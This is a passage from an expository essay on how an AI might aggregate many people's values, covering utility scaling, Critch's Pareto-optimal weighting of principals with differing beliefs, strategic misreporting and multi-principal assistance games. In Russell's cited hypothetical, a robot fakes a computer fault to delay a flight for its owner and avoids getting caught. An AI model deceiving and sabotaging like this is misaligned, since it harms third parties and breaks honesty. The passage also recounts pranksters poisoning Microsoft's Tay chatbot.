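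In Ana and Ben's case, for example, D can be set at zero and the two given equal weight, with Ana's utilities multiplied by 1.8 and Ben's by 2. A and B then each total 2, C totals 1.8, and D totals 0, so the utilitarian accepts any lottery between A and B. The egalitarian chooses the lottery with a 5/9 chance of A, because only that one gives Ana and Ben 1 each. This is also the Nash bargaining solution. Range scaling gives Ben slightly too little influence for A and B to tie, and variance scaling gives him slightly too much.

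Garrabrant's argument still needs a zero point, which he thought of as a default world that everyone could improve on together. This is the same as the disagreement point. A critic of this line of work also objected that such rules are ways of making decisions and shouldn't be called a group's preferences. A group with vNM preferences can't prefer a lottery between A and B to both A and B, as with the last slice of pie.

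Computer scientists who study how much total utility a voting rule can lose still often assume that each voter's utilities add up to 1 or run from 0 to 1. Without an assumption about scale, no deterministic rule can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible total.

### Asking people to compare lives

Some philosophers, in a tradition that goes back to Harsanyi's 1953 paper, have tried to compare people's utilities using preferences themselves. In this tradition, people have *extended preferences* about whom to be as well as what should happen. For example, Agnes might prefer being Agnes and eating meat to being Brandon and eating meat. If everybody had the same extended preferences, these would determine who is better off than whom.

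In *Aggregating extended preferences*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) consider the case where people's extended preferences differ and a rule is needed to combine them. A problem like Arrow's then returns. Suppose the rule respects unanimity, treats people alike and meets Arrow's independence condition. Suppose also that whenever it ranks one life above a second, and the second above a third, it ranks the first above the third. Greaves and Lederman prove that, if people's preferences can vary enough, everyone then has a veto, as in the fairest of the rules that Gibbard studied. A single person who still saw education as a burden after ideal reflection could stop the rule from ranking an educated life above an otherwise identical uneducated one.

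They advise anyone who wants to keep extended preferences to give up independence. One could, for example, adapt a rule that picks the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with people's own rankings. They don't recommend Borda's points system. Someone willing to rely on an option's position in a ranking could use it to compare people's ordinary preferences, without asking anybody to imagine being someone else.

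Greaves and Lederman also have doubts about range scaling and similar rules. A choice of ice cream may matter more to Kate than to John, but a rule that scales over the flavours on offer treats it as equally important to both. The problem is less obvious if the rule scales over everything that could possibly happen, but then it is unclear what counts as possible. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord can partly avoid the objection, because they don't insist that equal variances reveal how much things matter to people. One can also adopt equal variances as a fair way to share influence, even if some people do care more than others.

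CEV could in principle use extended preferences, since the AI could extrapolate how each person would compare lives. But if people's comparisons still differed, the AI would need a rule for combining them before it could put everyone's utilities on one scale.

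## Pareto-optimal AI for principals who disagree about facts, 2017 to 2018

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities, but people who might share a powerful AI system often disagree about what will happen as well as about what they want. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), Andrew Critch, who worked at MIRI and CHAI, showed that a machine that gives each party's interests a fixed weight can then leave everyone it serves worse off than necessary. He derived a rule that avoids this. The machine judges each party's interests by that party's own beliefs, and over time it gives more weight to the parties whose beliefs better predicted what it observes.

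*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) presented the same result for *principals*, the people an AI system acts for. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) then tried out the rule in a small program.

The principals might be a couple buying a household robot, or two nations deciding whether to build a powerful AI together. If the nations can't agree on what a shared system should do, they may build separate ones and race each other, which leaves less time to make either safe. Critch wanted to make sharing more attractive. MIRI's *New paper* (2017), which announced the result, argued that developers already have strong reasons to cooperate, because whether a superintelligence serves anyone's values matters far more than whose values it serves. But developers also disagree about how hard alignment is,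 so they don't all see those reasons.

### A cake of unknown colour

In Critch's example, a robot is about to divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure the robot will see a red cake and Bob is 90% sure it will see a green one.

Suppose the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this policy, and so does Bob. Both prefer it to sharing the cake equally, which would give them 20 each.

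A robot with fixed weights can't give them this. If Alice's weight is *r* and Bob's is 1 − *r*, then once the robot has seen the cake, giving it all to Alice scores 30*r*, giving it all to Bob scores 30(1 − *r*), and halving it scores 20. The robot therefore halves the cake if *r* is between 1/3 and 2/3, gives it to Alice if *r* is higher, and gives it to Bob if *r* is lower, whatever the colour. At exactly 2/3, halving the cake and giving it all to Alice score the same, so the robot could choose between them based on the colour, but Bob would never get more than half. Whatever *r* is, at least one of them expects less than 27.

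Critch and Russell compare this to a bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The answer may not affect anything else the two bettors do, but once they have staked $100 on it, it matters a great deal to whoever has to pay.

### The rule and why it holds

Critch models the machine as acting in a series of steps. At each step it observes something about the world and then acts. Write *h* for its history, meaning everything it has observed and done so far. A policy is Pareto-optimal if, for some pair of starting weights, it always picks the action *x* that maximises

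*w*₁ × *P*₁(*h*) × *E*₁(*x*, *h*) + *w*₂ × *P*₂(*h*) × *E*₂(*x*, *h*)

The symbols with a 1 belong to Alice and those with a 2 to Bob:

- *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the starting weights. They add up to 1, and neither is negative.
- *P*₁(*h*) is the probability that Alice's original beliefs gave to the machine's observations so far, given the actions it took.
- *E*₁(*x*, *h*) is the utility that Alice would expect if the machine did *x* now and kept to its policy afterwards. It depends on her own beliefs, updated on what the machine has seen.

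Since *E*₁ and *E*₂ depend on what the machine will do later, one works out the last step first and then moves backwards. Only the ratio between the two weights matters, so we can scale them to add up to 1 at every step. Alice's current weight is then

*w*₁*P*₁(*h*) / (*w*₁*P*₁(*h*) + *w*₂*P*₂(*h*))

If Alice and Bob share the same beliefs, *P*₁ and *P*₂ are always equal and the weights never move, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

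The proof starts with Alice and Bob each judging a policy by their own expected utility, before anyone switches the machine on. Critch assumes that the machine can choose between policies by lottery. As in *A fungibility theorem*, every Pareto-optimal policy then maximises a weighted sum, here *w*₁ times Alice's expected utility plus *w*₂ times Bob's. The only difference is that Alice's and Bob's expectations use different probabilities.

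Critch then treats the weights as probabilities. Imagine a person who knows that a coin was tossed with probability *w*₁ of heads, but not how it landed. If it landed heads, the world works as Alice believes and only her utility counts. If it landed tails, the world works as Bob believes and only his counts. This person's expected utility equals the weighted sum, so the same policies maximize both.

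The standard way to serve an uncertain person is to update their probabilities by Bayes' rule. Each observation makes heads more likely if Alice's beliefs predicted it better than Bob's did. The formula for the updated probability of heads is also the formula for Alice's current weight.

A Pareto-optimal machine must act as if predicting the weather well made Alice's values correct, even though the coin is imaginary and nobody has to believe this. Critch speculated that this might explain why some people feel that observing the world can answer moral questions. If someone's mind worked roughly like this machine, a shift in weight between outlooks might feel like discovering which one is right.

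### A bet that both accept

Suppose the weights start equal, and that Alice gives some event a probability of 0.9 while Bob gives it 0.3. The machine then finds out whether it happens:

| | Alice's weight | Bob's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The event happens | 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75 | 0.25 |
| It doesn't happen | 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.35) = 0.125 | 0.875 |

If the cake is red, Alice's utility has weight 0.75, so giving her the whole cake scores 0.75 × 30 = 22.5. If it isn't, Bob's utility has weight 0.875, so giving him the whole cake scores 0.875 × 30 = 26.25. Both scores beat the 20 for halving it. Before they know the colour, Alice thinks the cake is 90% likely to be red, so she expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this policy. Bob thinks it is 70% likely not to be red, so he expects 0.7 × 30 = 21. Both therefore prefer the policy to half a cake each, which would give them 20.

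The shift in weights amounts to a bet because Alice gives up influence in a case she thinks unlikely and gains it in a case she thinks likely, while Bob, who has the opposite beliefs, makes the opposite trade. If the policy left out a bet that both wanted to make and the machine could settle, adding that bet would improve the policy in both their views.

Each of them also expects to gain influence overall. Alice expects her weight to average 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.6875, and Bob expects his to average 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.875, which is also 0.6875. Their expected weights add up to 1.375, but the actual weights always add up to 1. An onlooker who thought the event had a probability of 0.6, halfway between their views, would expect both weights to stay at 0.5 on average.

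The size of the shift doesn't depend on the units of Alice's and Bob's utilities. If the event happens, Alice's weight triples relative to Bob's, because 0.9 is three times 0.3. If it doesn't, Bob's weight grows sevenfold relative to hers.

### The frozen lake

Desai and colleagues ran their program in a modified FrozenLake, a simple simulation in which an agent moves around a grid. In one version of the lake, every move works, while in the other, a move fails with probability 0.2 and the agent slides onto a different neighbouring square. The agent always knows where it is, but it doesn't know which version it is in.

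Principal 1 wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that moves always work, while principal 2 wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that the ice was slippery. Desai and colleagues computed the agent's policy in advance with a standard approximate planning method, calculating what the agent should do at 331 sample divisions of belief between the two principals' versions of the environment.

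They first put the agent on a lake where moves always work. It set off toward goal 2, but each successful move counted in favour of Principal 1. By the ninth frame, after eight successes in a row, it turned and headed for goal 1. Principal 1 was certain those eight moves would succeed, while Principal 2 gave them a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 0.17. If the weights had started equal, they would by then have been about 0.86 for Principal 1 and 0.14 for Principal 2.

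On the slippery lake, the agent slipped on its first move. Principal 1 had given this a probability of zero, so their weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2. A weight of zero can never recover, because the rule only multiplies it. Anyone who is completely certain of something therefore loses all their influence permanently if they turn out to be wrong.

Desai and colleagues also wanted to know when the losing principal would notice. At each point along the two routes, they ran 100 simulations of what would happen next if the losing principal's beliefs were true, and averaged that principal's rewards. Principal 2 would have stayed optimistic until about the ninth frame, when the agent turned away and their expected reward fell sharply. Principal 1 would have lost hope after the first slip. At these moments, a losing party might be tempted to stop cooperating.

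The experiment illustrates the theorem on two short routes, but no real people took part, so it can't show whether a losing party would keep the agreement. NeurIPS (2018), the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, published three reviews. One reviewer wanted more experiments, in worlds the agent can't fully see. Another objected to the term "reinforcement learning" because the agent works from models it already has instead of learning from rewards by trial and error.

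### What the parties still have to settle

The rule doesn't determine the starting weights. Critch noted that a machine serving only Alice is Pareto-optimal, though Bob would be unlikely to agree to it. The parties have to bargain over the weights, and the result will depend partly on what each could get without a deal.

Even when the parties agree on weights, several policies may tie, as in Wei Dai's example of the paperclip and staple parties. Some of the tied policies may leave one party worse off than it would be with no deal. Critch suggested altering the utilities very slightly to break the ties, but left the details for later work.

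A party that agrees to reasonable starting weights may still end up with almost no weight because its predictions were slightly wrong, even if they were about something that may have nothing to do with what it wants from the machine. Suppose the machine observes whether it rains each day. Alice gives rain a probability of 0.6 each day, Bob gives it 0.5, and it rains on 60% of days. If they start with equal weights, Alice's weight is about 0.88 after 100 days, and Bob's is about 0.00004 after 500.

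Bob agreed to this because he expected Alice to be the one who lost influence. He might still refuse to go on, and Critch and Russell say such contracts could help only if the principals remain willing to uphold them once the bets are settled. One NeurIPS reviewer doubted that people would insist on a Pareto-optimal policy at all, since they often prefer a fair result to an efficient one that favours somebody else.

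A bet about the difficulty of alignment would be especially hard to honour. Suppose pessimistic developers agree to share a machine on condition that it gives them more weight if alignment turns out to be hard. If they are right, the machine may not follow the agreed policy, so they may get nothing for winning the bet.

The rule also assumes that Alice and Bob still disagree after learning each other's beliefs. By Aumann's theorem, ideal reasoners in that position must have started from different probabilities. In practice, Bob may have seen something that Alice hasn't, in which case she should learn from his opinion instead of betting against it. Critch thought Alice might offer Bob some of her weight in exchange for the information, but had no procedure for such a trade.

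Critch also pointed out that the machine would have to learn people's beliefs and utilities, which they might misreport. Another problem is that his model treats the machine as separate from the world around it. He considered this the hardest problem, because someone could copy or simulate a real machine, perhaps to extort something from it.

### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Alice and Bob both want the robot to let the colour decide, but their reasons can't both be good. The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin called this *spurious unanimity*. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), which he wrote in 1997, he argued that such agreement gives an outside observer no reason to go along with it.

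Mongin imagined a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some want it because they expect foreign goods and ideas to sweep away their way of life, which they consider backward. The others love that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. An international organisation has offered to pay for the bridge if they agree. Mongin thought the organisation shouldn't treat their agreement as a reason to build, because each group supports the bridge because of a prediction that the other rejects.

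He argues generally that people's preferences alone don't give anyone else a reason to act. An observer has to look at the reasons behind them, and here those reasons conflict. *Philippe Mongin*, an obituary, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident. Few people would call that war a good idea just because both sides chose it.

In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (2013), Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler turned this concern into a test. Everyone must prefer the new option to the old one, and there must also be a single set of beliefs under which they would all still prefer it. The cake policy fails because Alice would prefer it to half a cake only if the probability of red were above 2/3, and Bob only if it were below 1/3.

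People who disagree can still pass the test. Agnes has an idea for a company and thinks it has a 90% chance of success. Barry gives it only 30%, but he is willing to put up the million dollars it needs in return for half the profit. Their probabilities are the same as Alice's and Bob's in the worked example, but this deal moves a risk from someone who doesn't want it to someone who doesn't mind it, and both would accept it if they shared Agnes's belief or if they shared Barry's. Critch's rule allows both kinds of deal and doesn't distinguish between them.

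Bets can also waste resources. In *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014) describe the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson arguing over what is inside a pillow. Joe is 90% sure that the filling is natural, and Bob is 90% sure that it isn't. They bet $100, but they have to cut the pillow open to settle the bet, and the winner must pay $50 to replace it. Each expects to gain $35, but together they will lose $50 whoever is right. A machine that followed Critch's rule, with equal weights on their money, would also cut the pillow open.

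The cake policy is wasteful in the same way. It produces a total utility of 30 whatever the colour, while halving the cake produces 40. One can also show the waste without adding Alice's and Bob's utilities together. If Alice's beliefs are right, the policy gives her an expected utility of 27 and Bob 3. Giving her the whole cake with probability 0.7, and halving it otherwise, would still give her 27 but would give Bob 6. If Bob's beliefs are right, the same is true with the names swapped.

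How much this matters depends on what the machine is for. If Alice and Bob are adults dividing their own cake, most people would let them bet. But Critch also wanted to persuade rivals to share a machine instead of racing each other to build one, and rivals who expect to win their bets will find the deal more attractive. A machine that allowed no such bets might never be built, even though it would pass Gilboa and colleagues' test.

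The objection is much stronger if the principals are governments, because they would be betting with the future of people who had no part in the agreement. Under a Pareto-optimal policy, one nation's people could lose nearly all influence over the AI because their government was overconfident. Someone who wanted the AI to serve everyone well would have good reason to prevent that, even if both governments had agreed to the policy.

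### What economists already had

Economists had studied group decisions under conflicting beliefs for decades. In *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy*, Wilson (1967) derived a Pareto-optimal policy for a group that makes a series of payments to its members. In the special case he solved, the group acts like one individual whose probability estimates and attitude to risk combine those of its members.

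Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, considered groups that combine their members' beliefs into one set of probabilities and separately combine their members' values into one set of utilities. They proved that if such a procedure respects unanimous beliefs and always gives a Pareto-optimal result, one member must dictate the group's beliefs. Mongin proved a related theorem in 1995 for a broader model of choice under uncertainty.

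Critch's machine avoids these results by evaluating Alice's utility using Alice's beliefs and Bob's utility using Bob's, without ever forming a single set of beliefs for the group. As a result, it acts as if the colour of the cake mattered, although neither Alice nor Bob cares about it.

The closest precedent comes from the study of financial markets. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) asked whether markets favour traders with more accurate beliefs. They showed that in any Pareto-optimal division of consumption in their model, people's beliefs and patience determine whose share shrinks to nothing.

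*Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets*, a QuantEcon lecture on their work, gives the example of a planner who divides a fixed amount of a good between two people in every period. The planner weights each person by the same formula as Critch's. Each person's utility is the logarithm of what they consume, so their weight is also their share of the good. With the numbers in the worked example, Alice would get 75% of the good if the event happened and 12.5% if it didn't.

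The lecture also simulates 100 periods, starting from equal weights. Averaged over 10,000 runs, the person whose beliefs were correct ended up with practically everything. When the truth was an even mixture of the two views, one person still ended up with 92% on average, because their beliefs were closer to the truth. If two people hold different beliefs that are equally far from the truth, each person's share keeps swinging between almost nothing and almost everything. Competitive markets can produce the same divisions without a planner, if people can trade claims on every possible event.

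None of the three AI papers cites this work. The two from 2017 cite Harsanyi, Nash and later research on bargaining, while the 2018 paper cites only Harsanyi from economics. The comparisons in all three are mainly with computer science research on machines with several objectives, where their authors found nothing about conflicting beliefs. Two of the three NeurIPS reviewers also thought the work was new, and none of the three mentioned the economics research.

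The formula for the weights was therefore not new, but Critch applied it to a different problem. In the lecture's example, nobody's actions affect which events occur, and people care only about how much they consume. Critch's machine can change the world it observes, and its principals can care about any sequence of events. He proved the result with only basic mathematics, and took this as a sign that more easy discoveries remained in what he called "machine implementable social choice theory".

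### Other ways to combine beliefs

Economists and philosophers have since looked for ways to give a group one consistent set of beliefs without deferring to spurious unanimity. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, considered a group that maximises expected utility and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. If the group also meets a minimal Pareto condition and a continuity condition, it must combine its members' values by a weighted sum and their beliefs by a geometric average.

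To average Alice's probability of 0.9 and Bob's of 0.3 geometrically, first calculate √(0.9 × 0.3), which is about 0.52, and then do the same for the event not happening, √(0.1 × 0.7), which is about 0.26. Scaled to add up to 1, these become 0.66 and 0.34. With equal weights on their utilities, a group using this average would halve the cake whatever its colour. Alice and Bob would both have preferred the bet beforehand, but with the even split both would get some cake.

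Gilboa and colleagues describe another approach, which applies the Pareto condition only where people agree about the relevant probabilities. A group can then average its members' utilities and probabilities without making anyone a dictator. But the condition may then rarely apply to the largest decisions. As *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) points out, it isn't clear that objective probabilities exist for one-off events, such as a hypothetical war or financial crisis in 2060. The arrival of a powerful AI that two nations might share is also a one-off event.

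## People who misreport what they want

Critch's machine, like every other rule described so far, requires information about what its principals want and believe. If the principals have to supply that information themselves, they may have a reason to lie. For example, when the AI added up Ana, Bo and Cy's ratings of options A, B and C, B beat A by 2.8 to 2. Ana had rated A at 1 and B at 0.9. If she alone lies and rates B at 0, B's total drops to 1.9 and A wins. Ana gains 0.1, while Cy, who wanted only B, gets 0 instead of 1. Cy can't respond by exaggerating, because Cy's honest ratings of 0 for A and 1 for B are already the lowest and highest possible.

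### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A rule is *strategy-proof* if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that any strategy-proof rule that has at least three possible winners and doesn't use chance makes somebody a dictator. In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973), Gibbard derived this from a more general result that covers any way of asking people what they want, so asking for utilities instead of rankings doesn't help.

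Under most rules, people can gain by lying only in some situations, and they need to know something about what others will report. The theorem doesn't cover rules that use lotteries or payments, or cases where there are limits on what people can want.

The simplest lottery picks one person at random and gives them their favourite option. Nobody gains by lying, but the result can be poor. With Ana, Bo and Cy, A wins two times in three and B wins otherwise, so the expected total is 2.27 instead of 2.8. Gibbard showed in 1977 that any strategy-proof rule that always picks a Pareto-optimal option must be a lottery over dictators, so other lotteries offer little more. Yudkowsky came to reject a lottery of this kind as a fallback for bargaining because of what a few fanatics could do with it.

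Payments work by charging people for the harm their reports do to others. Suppose a rating of 1 means that an option is worth $1,000. If Ana is honest, B wins with or without her report, so she pays nothing. If she lies, A wins instead. Bo gains $100 and Cy loses $1,000, so Ana owes $900, which is more than the $100 she gains. Economists call this a VCG mechanism, after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. No one can gain by lying under it, but it measures everyone's preferences in money, which gives rich people more influence.

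If people's preferences fit a simple pattern, a rule may remove the reason to misreport them without using chance or money. The computer scientist Nisarg Shah teaches the standard case, in which the options lie along a line and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Suppose three people want a room at 18, 20 and 25 degrees. If the thermostat takes the average request, it sets the room to 21, and the third person can get 25 by asking for 37. If it takes the middle request, it sets the room to 20, even if the third person asks for 37.

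The town's choice doesn't fit this pattern, because the clinic, the park and housing are each somebody's last choice. If the three options lay on a line, nobody would rank the middle one last.

### Exaggerating and sulking

In 2010 a LessWrong commenter pointed out that people could cheat a rule that adds up utilities or tries to equalise them by exaggerating how much they care and sulking when they don't get their way. The commenter called this "acting like a toddler". Exaggeration works on a rule that adds up utilities. Seeming miserable whatever happens doesn't work on that rule, because it lowers the person's reported utility for every outcome by the same amount, but it does work on a rule that helps whoever is worst off.

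Another commenter suggested giving each person a budget of points. Two people who expect to make 100 decisions together in a year could each get 1,000 points to divide among those decisions, so that neither could claim to care enormously about everything. In a simpler version that the commenter used with friends, each person rated how much they cared about a decision from 1 to 5, and whoever cared more decided. A budget limits how much people can exaggerate overall, but they can still choose where to exaggerate. If Ana knows that her friend doesn't mind which film they see, she can claim to care only slightly about the film and save her points for dinner.

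In a footnote to *Normalising utility as willingness to pay*, Armstrong wrote in 2019 that range scaling would give people a reason to lie, but that this was "unavoidable in bargaining anyway". Nash's solution has the same problem. Suppose two people are dividing 100 coins and get nothing if they don't agree. One person's utility is the number of coins they get, and the other's is its square root, which makes them more cautious about gambles. Nash's solution gives the cautious person only 33 coins, but they could get 50 by pretending to have the same utility function as the other person. Nash had assumed that the bargainers know each other's preferences in full, which rules out this kind of lie.

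Demski asked in 2020 whether a better scale could make people honest. Suppose Ana knows nothing about the other ratings, and each extra point she gives an option raises its chance of winning by the same small amount. Under range scaling, she should give 1 to every option she likes more than her average of 0.63 and 0 to the rest, so she should now exaggerate her rating of B to 1. Under variance scaling, her ratings have the same spread whatever she reports, which limits her total influence. She does best to divide that influence in proportion to what she really wants, so in this case she should report honestly.

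Demski described variance scaling as strategy-proof if everyone agrees on how likely each outcome is, and asked whether some variant could work when they disagree. But agreement on probabilities isn't enough if Ana also knows what Bo and Cy will report. Under variance scaling with equal weight on the three options, B beats A by 6.12 to 4.45 if everyone rates honestly. If Ana reports B as worth 0, A wins by 4.35 to 4.12. Gibbard's theorem implies that no other scale can make honesty best in every case, unless it makes somebody a dictator.

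At best, a scale can encourage people to report honestly only when they know little about each other. After a discussion with a voting theorist, Demski thought range scaling was probably better in practice anyway. If everyone exaggerates, range scaling becomes approval voting, in which people mark the options they find acceptable, and Demski thought that was a fairly good way to vote.

### An AI that reads minds

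An AI that carries out CEV wouldn't have to ask people what they want, so lying about it would be useless if the AI could read their minds reliably. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that his real motive for killing Steve is hatred, whatever Fred tells people.

But people can also change what they want. Ana could dwell on B's faults until she really found it as bad as C. The AI would then correctly read her rating of B as 0, and A would win. Demski suggested that this may already happen in politics, where outrage and black-and-white thinking could make people's preferences count for more.

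If the AI bargains on people's behalf instead of adding up their utilities, a person can get a larger share by becoming more willing to fight. In the earlier example of dividing 100 coins, someone who would still get 40 coins without a deal got 70 with one. A person who came to enjoy conflict as much as owning 40 coins would also get 70, even if a fight would leave them with no coins.

Extrapolation might undo some of these changes. If Ana would stop hating B once she had thought about why she started, CEV should ignore the hatred. One commenter on Demski's post argued that a person's extrapolated volition should depend on their general strategy for changing themselves, not on the version of themselves they have become. But people often come to endorse views they adopted for convenience. The AI would have to decide whether to start from Ana before or after the change, and her two selves might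 disagree about which to use.

Without lying, people can also change each other or change who exists, and the discussion of *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* covered both. Counting only the people alive on some past date wouldn't stop them from changing each other afterwards. To prevent that, the AI would have to start from their minds as they were on that date, which means reconstructing the minds of those who have since changed or died.

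### Learning from behaviour

In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) proposed that machines should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain about what those preferences are, and learn about them from what people do.

A machine that serves only its owner is easiest to describe. In Russell's example, a robot called Robbie works for Harriet, who has double-booked her wedding anniversary with a meeting. Robbie solves her problem by faking a computer fault that delays the plane of the person she is due to meet. Russell argues that making Harriet legally liable for what Robbie does wouldn't stop him, because he would take care not to get caught.

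At the other extreme, Robbie could care equally about everyone. When Harriet comes home hungry after a long day, he tells her to make her own dinner because people in Somalia need him more. Nobody would buy such a robot, so Russell thinks Robbie needs some loyalty to Harriet, perhaps in proportion to what she paid. Robin Hanson objected in his review, *Russell's Human Compatible*, that any extra weight on Harriet's interests could again lead Robbie to steal for her. He was less worried about loyal robots, because if nearly everyone had one, the robots would watch each other for cheating.

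Russell favours adding up people's utilities. He suspects that different people's scales don't differ by very large factors, and that machines could learn about them from observation and neuroscience. To allow for people who care about each other, he gives each person's utility two parts: their own well-being, and the other person's well-being multiplied by a caring factor. Suppose Alice is selfish, with a factor of 0, and Bob's factor is 0.5. Robbie then maximises

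(Alice's well-being) + (Bob's well-being + 0.5 × Alice's well-being)

so Alice's well-being counts one and a half times as much as Bob's. Russell accepts that the nicer person typically ends up with less. He argues that Bob would be at peace with this, and would even resist a transfer from Alice to himself.

A simple example suggests that a machine that learns from behaviour gives kind people a reason to seem selfish. If Robbie divides 100 coins between Alice and Bob, and each person's well-being is the square root of their coins, he gives Alice 69 and Bob 31 because Bob cares about Alice. Bob's utility, which includes his concern for Alice, is then about 9.7. It would be about 10.6 if each got 50 coins, and Bob can get that split by acting as if he didn't care about her.

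Russell's discussion of many humans doesn't cover this kind of pretence. He does suggest that machines should give little or no weight to sadism, and perhaps to envy, which also makes people happier when others lose. But he warns that someone who cares a lot about others and also envies them can look just like someone who cares a little and feels no envy. Anyone who knew that the machine gave no weight to envy would also have a reason to disguise their own.

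### Multi-principal assistance games

Russell and his colleagues at Berkeley took up the problem of misleading behaviour the following year. They had already studied *assistance games*, in which a robot helps one person and has to learn that person's preferences, so the person benefits from teaching it well. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) considered a robot that tries to maximise the sum of several people's utilities. Each of those people may do better if the robot misunderstands what they want.

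Fickinger and colleagues tested whether a person could benefit from misreporting what they want, using two simulated people on a grid of 30 squares. Each person showed a robot a route, and the robot looked for goals that would explain both routes. One person valued two features of the squares almost equally and didn't care about a third. An honest demonstration was this person's best choice when the other person cared only about the first feature. When the other person cared only about the third, a program found a misleading route that worked better.

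Misleading the robot is simple because it tries to match the average of the demonstrations. If you want it to visit a garden 10 times and the other person's route visits it twice, your route should visit it 18 times. In a follow-up paper that December, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) showed that a computer can find the best misleading route efficiently, so the calculation isn't hard enough to stop people from misleading the robot.

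In both papers, the proposed protection against misreporting is that people get less of what they want while they demonstrate false preferences. In the *bandit game*, named after slot machines, each option is an arm that people can pull. Whoever pulls an arm gets what it is worth to them, while the robot sees only which arm they pulled. Each person pulls *T* times, and then the robot makes one choice for everybody. To mislead the robot, people have to keep pulling arms they like less.

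Suppose the robot treats the arm each person pulls most often as that person's vote, and chooses the arm with the most votes. To cast a false vote, Ana must pull something other than her favourite at least half the time. If her favourite is better than anything else by at least *ε*, this costs her at least *εT*/2. If no option is worth more than *C* to her, she can't gain more than *C* from the robot's choice. Lying therefore never pays if

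*T* > 2*C*/*ε*

With *C* = 1 and *ε* = 0.1, more than 20 pulls each are enough to make everyone report honestly. The rule has no dictator and more than two possible winners. Gibbard's theorem doesn't apply to it because people get something from their votes as well as from the result.

People have less reason to lie about what they want if each also gets whatever they vote for. Suppose there are three voters and three options, ties are settled at random, and each voter's utilities add up to 1. Your utilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two voters choose your second and third choices. An honest vote produces a three-way tie, worth 1/3 to you on average, while voting for your second choice makes it win, which is worth 0.4, so lying is better. But if you also get whatever you vote for, honesty is worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and lying is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. According to the December paper,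 adding this benefit reduces the share of possible preferences that could make lying worthwhile from 1/3 to 1/9.

These results apply best when the robot matters little compared with what people do for themselves. In the December paper's grid experiment, the strategic person became honest only when they gave their own route more than about 100 times as much weight as the robot's. If an AI could reshape the world, its actions would matter far more to people than their own, so hardly any demonstration would matter enough to make honesty worthwhile. Fickinger and colleagues confirm that Gibbard's theorem applies again when demonstrations matter little enough.

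### Sharing control

Honest votes also don't give the robot enough information. If one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6, the middle option has the highest total, but neither person would choose it first. Fickinger and colleagues therefore designed a method that gets people to reveal their whole ranking.

The robot lets people take turns choosing an option, and carries out a choice only if that person hasn't made it before. Since people prefer to get good things sooner, they choose options in order of preference, starting with their favourite. An option gets 1 point for each person who chooses it first, 1/2 for each who chooses it second, 1/3 for each who chooses it third, and so on. After every round, there is a small chance that the robot stops and picks an option completely at random. If it gets through all the rounds, which happens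 half the time, it picks an option with probability proportional to its points.

Fickinger and colleagues prove that, with *M* options, the best possible total is at most a constant times √(*M* log *M*) times the expected total from this method. Going from 100 options to 10,000 makes this bound only about 14 times as large.

The method can work badly for a small group. If Ana, Bo and Cy used it, and Cy chose A before C, the final choice would be A about 39% of the time, B 35% and C 26%, even though C is nobody's favorite. Most people would probably put up with Ana's lie to avoid that.

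### Pranksters and language models

The December paper's real-world example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from its conversations, and pranksters taught it to make racist comments in less than a day. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive messages have consequences. That might have stopped the pranksters. But consequences make people more honest only if they are worse for those who lie, and these could also have silenced people with sincere opinions that their employers disliked.

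Developers now train language models partly on people's judgments of the models' answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied labellers who misreport their judgments to pull a model toward their own preferences. They showed that labellers can gain by misreporting under existing methods, including some designed to respect diverse preferences, and that one such labeller can do arbitrarily large damage to total utility.

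Buening and colleagues also proved that with *k* labellers, any strategy-proof method, meaning one where no labeller can gain by lying, can in the worst case do *k* times worse than the best policy. Letting one randomly chosen labeller decide already guarantees, on average, a *k*th of the best total utility, if nobody's utility is negative. They instead propose estimating each labeller's preferences separately and combining them with a cautious version of the median, much like setting the thermostat to the middle request. If the data cover enough of the model's possible behaviour, a labeller gains little by lying, and the result approaches the best policy as the number of labellers and judgments grows.

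## What academic and other critics said at the time, 2010 to 2020

Yudkowsky, Mennen, Armstrong and Critch disagreed about how an AI should combine people's values, but they were all looking for a workable method. From 2010 onwards, other writers questioned parts of the project. Some wanted people, not a machine, to combine the values. One didn't want humanity's values to govern the future at all, and another thought that technical choices in the proposals concealed moral ones.

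### The case for extrapolation

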